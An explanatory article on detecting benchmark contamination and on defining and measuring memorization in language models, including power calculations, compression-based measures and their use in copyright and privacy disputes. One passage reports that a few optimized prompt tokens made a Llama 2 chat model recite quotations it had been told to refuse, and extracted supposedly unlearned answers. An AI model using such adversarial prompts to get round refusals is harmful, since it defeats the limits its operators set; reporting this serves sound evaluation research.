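One cause of failure was that the auditors compared mismatched questions. LLM Dataset Inference got 28 of 32 results right on parts of the Pile, where training and test documents come from the same source. All four errors were on web pages, where it missed the training data at every model size.

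The method did worse on OLMo 2, an open model that trained on the training questions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It correctly detected this, but for all three sizes of the model it also wrongly reported training on the training questions of MMLU and of DROP, a reading test. Zarzecki and colleagues suggest that the training and test questions in these two benchmarks differ in difficulty or style. The method was right in 12 of the 18 OLMo 2 cases, while always answering "not contaminated" would have been right in 15.

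The other cause was the small size of benchmarks. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference learned to write imitations from only 2,000 documents per dataset, and the imitations were poor. A classifier that saw only the wording could tell them from real text with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.90, so the membership scores could add little. For web pages and the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, adding these scores raised the AUROC only from 0.880 to 0.899.

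Zarzecki and colleagues then repeated the test with imitations from a generator trained on nearly the full datasets. Wording alone now gave an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.57, and the number of correct results rose from 12 to 23 out of 32. The method can work, but it needs far more text than most benchmarks contain.

LLM Dataset Inference missed most of the contamination in a test on seven medical models. All seven had trained on the training questions of two medical exams, giving 14 cases to detect. The method found four, all from the same exam. It raised no false alarms on the 14 test-question cases, so it was right in 18 of 28 cases, only slightly better than the 14 it would have gotten right by never reporting contamination.

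The methods also use a fairly loose threshold. They flag a benchmark as contaminated when the p-value is below 0.1, so even with perfectly matched questions, they would wrongly flag about one clean benchmark in ten.

### How much contamination a test can detect

If an audit finds nothing, the benchmark may be clean or the audit may be too weak. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) presents a calculation for telling these cases apart before running the audit. Suppose a model has seen a fraction α of a benchmark's questions, and an auditor tests m of them. The calculation uses a score's efficacy e, the difference between its averages for seen and unseen questions divided by its standard deviation for unseen ones.

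The strength of the evidence is proportional to α × e × √m. For an 80 percent chance of detecting contamination (the test's power) and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the auditor needs approximately

m = (2.49 / (α × e))²

Solving the formula for α gives the smallest fraction an audit can reliably detect. The table lists this fraction for three efficacies, assuming the auditor also has very many clean questions for comparison. The AUROC values assume bell curves with equal spread.

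| Efficacy | AUROC | 200 questions | 1,000 questions | 10,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 0.55 | 98% | 44% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 35% | 16% | 5% |
| 1.2 | 0.80 | 15% | 7% | 2% |

The zlib ratio has an AUROC of 0.55 on Pythia's prose. At that AUROC, an audit of 1,000 questions can reliably detect contamination only if the model has seen nearly half of them. If the audit finds nothing, 20 or 30 percent of the questions may still have leaked.

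A better score can help only up to a point. Let ρ measure how differently the model responds to seen and unseen questions (formally, the square root of the chi-square divergence between the two sets of responses). No score can have an efficacy above ρ, and for any test with a false-alarm rate of τ,

power ≤ τ + ½ √((1 + α²ρ²)ᵐ − 1)

If ρ is 0.5, the model has seen 5 percent of the questions, and the auditor tests 100 questions with a 5 percent false-alarm rate, no method can have power above 18 percent. If training leaves no trace in the model's responses, ρ is zero and testing more questions doesn't help.

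### Testing the calculation

Shihab and colleagues tested their predictions by randomly splitting collections of text in half and continuing to train small open models on one half. The halves should differ only by chance, so any systematic difference in a model's scores has to come from training. To check the splits, they also ran a classifier on the texts without the model's responses. Its AUROC was close to 0.5 in most of these tests. It had reached 0.95 in an earlier test where the seen and unseen texts came from different collections, so an auditor could easily have mistaken differences in content for memorization.

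The simple formula for m recommended too few texts in all nine settings that passed the check, and the real power was between 1 and 74 percent instead of 80. The efficacy stayed fairly stable between samples. Shihab and colleagues suspect that the bell-curve approximation is inaccurate for small numbers of texts, but they didn't isolate the cause. A slower method, which simulates the whole test many times before recommending a number, achieved a power of 79 to 92 percent in eight settings and gave no number in the ninth.

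The zlib ratio was one of five scores in these experiments. In a smaller trial, it had the highest efficacy of the five, 1.20, for a Pythia model with 160 million parameters and text from Wikipedia. If the model has seen 20 percent of the texts, the formula gives 107 texts, or about 190 after adjusting for the auditors having only 250 clean texts. The test had a power of 99 percent with 190 texts, so the formula overestimated the number needed in this case. The simulation gave no recommended number up to 192.

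This is the best result for the zlib ratio in the study, but the classifier could tell the two halves apart slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.547, so the setting fails a stricter version of the check. The model had also just trained on the seen texts, whereas a model may have trained on text from an ordinary web crawl only once, long before the end of training. An auditor shouldn't expect an efficacy of 1.20 for such text.

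The type of exposure also matters. In another experiment, Shihab and colleagues trained the same small model on four copies each of questions from SQuAD, a reading test, and compared its loss with that of a matched model that had not seen them. The difference was 1.01 standard deviations for exact copies, 0.70 for paraphrases and 0.44 for questions with the words in a different order. Training on only the answers had no detectable effect, so a check based on loss may miss leaked answers.

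Shihab and colleagues devised a lower bound on the fraction of a benchmark that has leaked. The bound makes few assumptions about the scores, but it never rose above zero in their experiments. Confirming that 10 or 20 percent of a benchmark had leaked would require between about 3,500 and 79,000 texts in each group, and few benchmarks are that large.

They haven't yet tested whether their calculation would have predicted the failures that Zarzecki and colleagues found. The calculation also requires examples known to be in the model's training data and others known not to be, which outsiders rarely have for a commercial model.

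### When later training removes the signal

Later training can also weaken the signal. *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that it reduced the loss test's average AUROC across six benchmarks from 0.755 to 0.613, while the model's benchmark scores remained inflated. The zlib ratio was close to chance from the start and fell from 0.534 to 0.481.

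A negative result therefore can't show that a model with a secret training history wasn't trained on the benchmark, no matter how many questions the auditor tests. Evaluating models on newly published text, as *Uncheatable Eval* does, avoids much of this problem. For older benchmarks, Zarzecki and colleagues consider open records of the training data the most reliable evidence, because anyone can search them for the questions.

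## Defining memorization by code length

A model can train on a novel and retain almost nothing of it. Membership tests such as the zlib ratio check only whether the novel was in the training data, so they don't show whether the model memorized it. Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen (2024), in *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models*, note that researchers have no generally accepted definition of memorization.

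A common test for memorization gives a model the beginning of a training text and checks whether the model continues it word for word. A developer can defeat this test by instructing the model to refuse. The test also gives false alarms, because a model can complete a text it has never seen if the rest is easy to guess. Definitions based on compression are meant to address these problems by measuring how much the model shortens the description of a text.

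### The shortest prompt that works

Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, ask how short a prompt can be and still make a model produce a given text exactly. Their adversarial compression ratio (ACR) is

ACR(M, y) = |y| / |x*|

where y is the text, x* is the shortest prompt that makes the model M produce it, and the bars count tokens. The model always picks its most probable next token, so each prompt has only one output. If a 4-token prompt produces a 24-token quotation, the ratio is at least 6. The prompt acts as the compressed file and the model as the decompressor.

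A training text counts as memorized if the ratio of its length to the length of the prompt that produces it is above a threshold τ, which Schwarzschild and colleagues set to 1 in their experiments. They reason that if the output is longer than the prompt, the rest must have come from the model's weights.

The prompt doesn't have to make sense. A search program looks for it as follows:

1. It starts with five random tokens.
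2. It repeatedly swaps tokens for others that make the target text more probable.
3. If the model produces the text exactly, the program tries again with one token fewer. If not, it tries with five more.
4. It stops when it has no promising length left to try, and keeps the shortest prompt that worked.

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²³ possible five-token prompts, and the program can try only a tiny fraction of them. Finding a prompt that works gives a lower bound on the ratio, but a failed search proves very little because the program may have missed a short prompt. Similarly, a text's compressed size gives only an upper bound, up to a constant, on its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the text.

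By this standard, the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model had memorized 47 of 100 famous quotations. The search found no prompt shorter than its target text when the targets were 100 strings of random tokens or news sentences from November 2023, after Pythia was trained. Schwarzschild and colleagues take both results as signs that the method doesn't produce false positives.

The test on random strings is weak because almost any method would pass it. At most about one random string in 50,000 can have a ratio above 1, whatever the model has learned. This follows from the same counting argument that limits lossless compressors.

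The news sentences are a better check, but the definition doesn't guarantee that unseen prose will have a ratio below 1. A prompt token can be any of 50,000, so it can carry up to 15.6 bits. A token of ordinary prose might carry 4 bits under a good model, so 20 tokens of unseen prose contain about 80 bits. Six prompt tokens could hold that many bits, which would give a ratio of 3.3. Pythia evidently can't decode prompts that efficiently, but another model might come closer.

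Unseen text sometimes passes the threshold. When Schwarzschild and colleagues had ChatGPT paraphrase the 100 quotations, 11 percent of the paraphrases had a ratio above 1, although Pythia's training data is older than ChatGPT. Pythia's memorization of the originals may explain this. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) uses the same kind of search to produce text from outside the training data, and concludes that meeting the criterion doesn't by itself justify a claim of memorization. It also points out that the prompt may contain words from the target, as one of its own did.

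The ratio is more convincing as a check on claims that a model has forgotten something. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained a small model, Phi-1.5, on questions and answers about 200 invented authors, then trained it to forget 5 percent of them. After 16 steps of this unlearning, the model couldn't complete any of the forgotten answers exactly, but short prompts still produced a considerable share of them. In another test, they told a Llama 2 chat model not to give famous quotations. It refused ordinary requests for them, but a few optimized tokens made it recite five.

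### Repetition and the threshold

A repetitive text can have a high ratio even if no one has written it before. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the prompt "repeat cat 1000 times". The prompt is far shorter than its output, but producing that output shows only that the model can follow instructions.

Schwarzschild and colleagues suggest that the threshold could instead be the ratio that a program such as gzip achieves on the same text. Since gzip has memorized nothing, a text would then count as memorized only if the model compresses it more than ordinary compression does. Suppose a five-token prompt makes a model write " cat" 50 times, with each " cat" a single token. The ACR is then at least 10. The text takes 200 bytes, which DEFLATE's fixed codes reduce to 8, a ratio of 25.

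| Threshold | Value for this text | Does a ratio of 10 count as memorized? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1 | Yes |
| DEFLATE data alone | 25 | No |
| Whole gzip file, with 18 extra bytes | 7.7 | Yes |

The correction works in principle, but the result here depends on whether the gzip header and footer are counted. These extra bytes also make the threshold too low for short texts without repetition. A 60-byte sentence has a gzip ratio of about 0.75, so even a prompt longer than the sentence could count as evidence of memorization. Schwarzschild and colleagues therefore tested SMAZ, a compressor designed for short strings. Far fewer of their texts counted as memorized when they used the SMAZ ratio as the threshold.

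A threshold based on gzip or SMAZ can't correct for regularities that those programs don't detect. The prompt "Count from 1 to 1000" has fewer than ten tokens and its output may have 2,000, so the ratio of output to prompt is over 200. gzip doesn't detect the counting rule, and it shrinks the list less than tenfold. Schwarzschild and colleagues call such prompts a grey area and set them aside because their main concern is creative work.

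### Subtracting what a model knows in general

Morris and colleagues want a definition that also handles counting and arithmetic. Their example is a training text that asks for 2¹⁰⁰ and gives the 31-digit answer. A model that can multiply will produce the answer whether or not it has seen the text, so most tests based on output would wrongly treat the text as memorized.

Their definition compares the trained model with a reference model that represents general knowledge of the language. If K(x | θ) is the length of the shortest description of the text x given the reference θ, and θ̂ is the trained model, then

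unintended memorization = K(x | θ) − K(x | θ, θ̂)

Unintended memorization is the number of bits saved by encoding a text with both the trained model and the reference model, rather than with the reference model alone. "Unintended" distinguishes it from generalization, which accounts for the rest of the information in the trained model about the text.

No program can compute these shortest descriptions, so Morris and colleagues replace them with code lengths. The code length of x is −log₂ p(x | θ) under the reference. With both models available, they use whichever gives x the higher probability. The estimate is therefore

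max(0, log₂ [p(x | θ̂) / p(x | θ)])

Apart from the floor at zero, this measure is the logarithm of the ideal membership score, with the reference model used in place of human writing. A reference model that can do arithmetic encodes the answer to 2¹⁰⁰ in almost no bits, so the trained model can save almost none. The reference model needs bits for every digit of a private telephone number, and a trained model that has memorized the number saves nearly all of them.

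### Random strings and capacity

To measure how much a model can store, Morris and colleagues needed data with no patterns to generalize from. They generated strings of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carries 11 bits and each string carries 704 bits. The best possible reference model is known exactly, because it gives every string the same probability. If a trained model needs only 100 bits to encode one of its training strings, it has memorized 604 bits of that string.

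They trained small models, with 100,000 to 20 million parameters, on larger and larger collections of these strings and added up the bits memorized. The models memorized small collections completely. With larger ones, the total stopped rising at a level roughly proportional to the number of parameters. For a model with 6.86 million parameters, the total levelled off at 25.1 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 complete strings.

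The main estimate is 3.6 bits per parameter. The average across model shapes was 3.51 bits with 16-bit parameters and 3.83 with 32-bit parameters, so doubling the precision added little. Individual 16-bit models ranged from 2.86 to 3.94. These figures are lower bounds, because a better training method might let the models store more.

If the estimate holds for much larger models, which the experiments don't establish, a model with 8 billion parameters can store about 29 billion bits, or 3.6 GB. That is about 0.002 bits for each of 15 trillion training tokens, so the model can't have memorized most of its training text. It could still have memorized a particular book, because a novel of 100,000 tokens, at 3 bits per token, would take up only about a hundred-thousandth of the capacity.

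Memorization was also very uneven in the experiments with real text. Morris and colleagues trained a 20-million-parameter model on more web text than it could store, and it usually memorized the passages with the rarest words most. The model could reproduce one of these, a Japanese sentence in a collection of mostly English text, from a single token.

The same experiments show why the completion test is unreliable. The researchers removed all duplicates, gave models the first 32 tokens of each passage and checked whether they produced the rest. Models trained on small sets completed every training passage. Models trained on very large sets still completed a few, but they completed nearly the same share of unseen passages, so generalization could account for all of these completions.

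### The choice of reference

For random strings, a known formula gives the reference code length, but for real text someone has to choose a reference model, and the result depends on that choice. Suppose a trained model needs 20 bits to encode a 100-token passage from a novel. How much of the passage counts as memorized depends on how many bits the reference model needs for it.

| Reference model | Bits under the reference | Estimated memorization |
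|---|---|---|
| Small, never saw the novel | 600 | 580 bits |
| Large, never saw the novel | 350 | 330 bits |
| Large, memorized the novel | 25 | 5 bits |

A weak reference makes ordinary knowledge of English look like memorization, while a reference that has memorized the same passage hides the trained model's memorization. The trained model is the same in all three rows and can recite the passage in each.

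Morris and colleagues used two kinds of reference model for web text. One had the same number of parameters as the trained model, and the other was whichever model predicted the test text best. Both had trained on a much larger collection that included the trained model's data. A reference model trained on so much text should retain little of any one passage, but whatever it does retain lowers the estimate of how much the trained model memorized.

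With the stronger reference model, measured memorization rose as the training set grew, then fell. Part of the fall comes from the comparison, because a small model trained on a lot of text predicts most passages worse than a larger reference model does, and the formula gives zero for those passages.

### A grammar with a known answer

An artificial language removes the need to choose a reference, because its rules determine the shortest code possible from general knowledge. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, built one with 60 tokens in six categories of ten. Every sentence has six tokens, with one from each of categories A, B, C, D and E in that order and one from category U at the start or end.

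A model that knows nothing gives each of the 60 tokens the same probability at every position, so a sentence takes

6 × log₂ 60 = 35.44 bits

A model that knows the grammar, but not which sentences were in the training data, has to specify the position of U (1 bit) and choose one of ten tokens six times:

1 + 6 × log₂ 10 = 20.93 bits

Knowing the grammar therefore saves 14.51 bits on every grammatical sentence, seen or unseen. If a trained model encodes a sentence it has seen in only 20.2 bits, the further 0.73 bits saved can't come from the grammar, so they must be specific to that sentence.

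The training set contained 1 million of the 2 million grammatical sentences. A model that had memorized the training set and gave each sentence in it the same probability would need log₂ 1,000,000 = 19.93 bits per sentence. No model can do better on average over the training set, so perfect memorization saves an average of only 1 bit per sentence more than the grammar does. Over 90 percent of a model's compression can therefore come from general rules even if it recalls its training set perfectly.

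Wang and colleagues trained three models of different sizes and compared the code lengths of seen and unseen sentences. In all three, both code lengths at first fell towards 20.93 bits, so the models were learning the grammar. In the smallest model, both stayed near that value. In the larger two, the code lengths of seen sentences later dropped below it, while those of unseen sentences rose above it. By the end, the largest model gave nearly every sampled training sentence a shorter code than nearly every unseen one.

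Morris and colleagues describe the opposite order, in which models memorize until they run out of capacity and only then begin to generalize. The two findings may be compatible, because Morris and colleagues compared models trained on datasets of different sizes, whereas Wang and colleagues followed each model through training on a single dataset. The grammar is also very simple, so a model may learn it sooner than the patterns of a natural language.

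### When recall and context disagree

In *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025) illustrate the same distinction with an English speaker and a German speaker who both learn to recite a German paragraph from memory. The German speaker relies less on rote memory because they could have guessed many of the words.

A recall-based measure gives both speakers the same score. In its simplest form, it counts a text as memorized when the model's loss falls below a fixed threshold. Ghosh and colleagues propose a "contextual" measure instead. It compares the model's loss on a text with the lowest loss that a similar model reaches at any point in training on the same data without that text:

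contextual memorization = (lowest loss without the text − loss with the text) / lowest loss without the text

The two measures can give opposite answers, as in these invented examples with a recall threshold of 0.2.

| Language | Lowest loss without the text | Loss with the text | Recall-based | Contextual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low entropy, easy to predict | 0.15 | 0.15 | Memorized | 0 |
| High entropy, hard to predict | 1.00 | 0.50 | Not memorized | 0.50 |

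Ghosh and colleagues found this kind of disagreement when they trained Mistral-7B on artificial languages and measured memorization at the point in training when the model predicted unseen strings best. With a threshold of 0.2, the recall-based measure counted nearly all the training strings in a low-entropy language as memorized, and none in a high-entropy one. The contextual measure counted only some of the low-entropy strings but nearly all of the high-entropy ones. Because it counts any improvement, however small, many of those high-entropy strings may be only slightly memorized.

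The measures also disagreed about which strings the model memorized first. In the low-entropy language, three strings of decreasing frequency passed the recall threshold after 6, 10 and 12 rounds of training. The contextual measure reversed this order. A frequent string shares more patterns with the rest of the data, so the model can predict it well without having seen it and takes longer to improve on that prediction.

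Calculating the contextual score exactly requires retraining the model once for each text, which is impractical for large models. For a rough check on real data, Ghosh and colleagues took 10,000 strings that earlier researchers had counted as memorized by a Pythia model. They tested these strings on OLMo-1B, which was trained on a different dataset. OLMo-1B reproduced 52 percent of them with at least 90 percent accuracy, and it matched or beat Pythia on 39 percent. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that most of the strings were predictable and that recall-based measures exaggerate memorization.

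General knowledge of language or code is enough to predict some of the strings, such as lists of consecutive dates and numbered variables, but not others. Both models perfectly reproduced a line of web code containing a long cryptographic hash, a string of characters that looks random. General knowledge could not predict the hash, so OLMo-1B must have seen it too. The same is probably true of a passage from the Bible and a software licence on the list. Because OLMo-1B, the reference model, has memorized some of the same text as Pythia, the check underestimates how much Pythia memorized.

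### What each definition can support in a dispute

An author who sues over a copied novel and a person who wants a telephone number removed from a model need different evidence.

| Measure | What the examiner needs | What a positive result supports | Likely objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall threshold | The model's loss on the text | The model can reproduce the text | The text is easy to predict |
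| Adversarial compression ratio | Usually the model's weights | A short prompt produces the exact text | The prompt or a simple rule supplied the content |
| Savings over a reference | Token probabilities from both models | The model holds information that the reference lacks | Another reference would give another answer |
| Contextual measure | The training data and a way to retrain | Training on this text made the difference | The calculation is expensive or approximate |

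The adversarial compression ratio suits copyright disputes because they often concern exact wording. Schwarzschild and colleagues chose to count tokens because a judge can watch a short prompt produce a page of a novel without understanding probabilities. Their search program normally needs the model's weights, so an outsider would need the developer's cooperation or a court order to use it on a commercial model.

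A developer could object that no customer would ever type such a prompt, but that matters more in a dispute about what the model's users receive than in one about what the model contains. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026), a legal article, separates these questions by describing memorization as a property of the model's probabilities and extraction as something that happens in its outputs. It compares training to lossy compression of the web, except that passages the model memorized exactly survive without loss.

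Savings in code length over a reference model are a suitable measure of what the disputed model contains, but the novel's author and the model's developer would disagree about which reference to use. The author would prefer a weak one, and the developer a strong one that might have trained on the same novel. A fair reference would be about as capable as the disputed model and trained on similar text, but without the novel or long quotations from it. Such a reference is hard to find for a famous book. If the only available references have also memorized the book, small savings don't show that the disputed model hasn't.

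Even a high score doesn't show where the model got the text. The model may have learned a famous sentence from many websites rather than from the author's book. The contextual measure comes closest to showing the source because it involves removing a specific text from the training data, but only if the examiner also removes the other copies.

In privacy disputes, the exact wording matters less than the connection between facts. Satvaty and colleagues give the example of a training text that contains John Smith's telephone number. If the model outputs the number in a differently worded sentence, a test for exact copies misses the leak. The adversarial compression ratio has a further weakness, because a prompt that names John Smith may have as many tokens as the number.

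Code lengths are easier to adapt to this case. Nine random digits take 30 bits under a reference not trained on the number. If the model encodes them in only 2 bits after each of several different sentences that mention John Smith, it has stored the connection between the name and the number, not just a sentence. An examiner would also have to try other names, in case the model tends to give the same number for everyone.

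A short prompt that still produces the number after John Smith's name is strong evidence against a developer's claim to have deleted it, but failing to find such a prompt doesn't confirm the deletion. Code lengths are better evidence of deletion, because if the number is gone, its digits should again take about 30 bits after each sentence that names John Smith. But the examiner has tested only those sentences, and a different one might still make the model produce the number.
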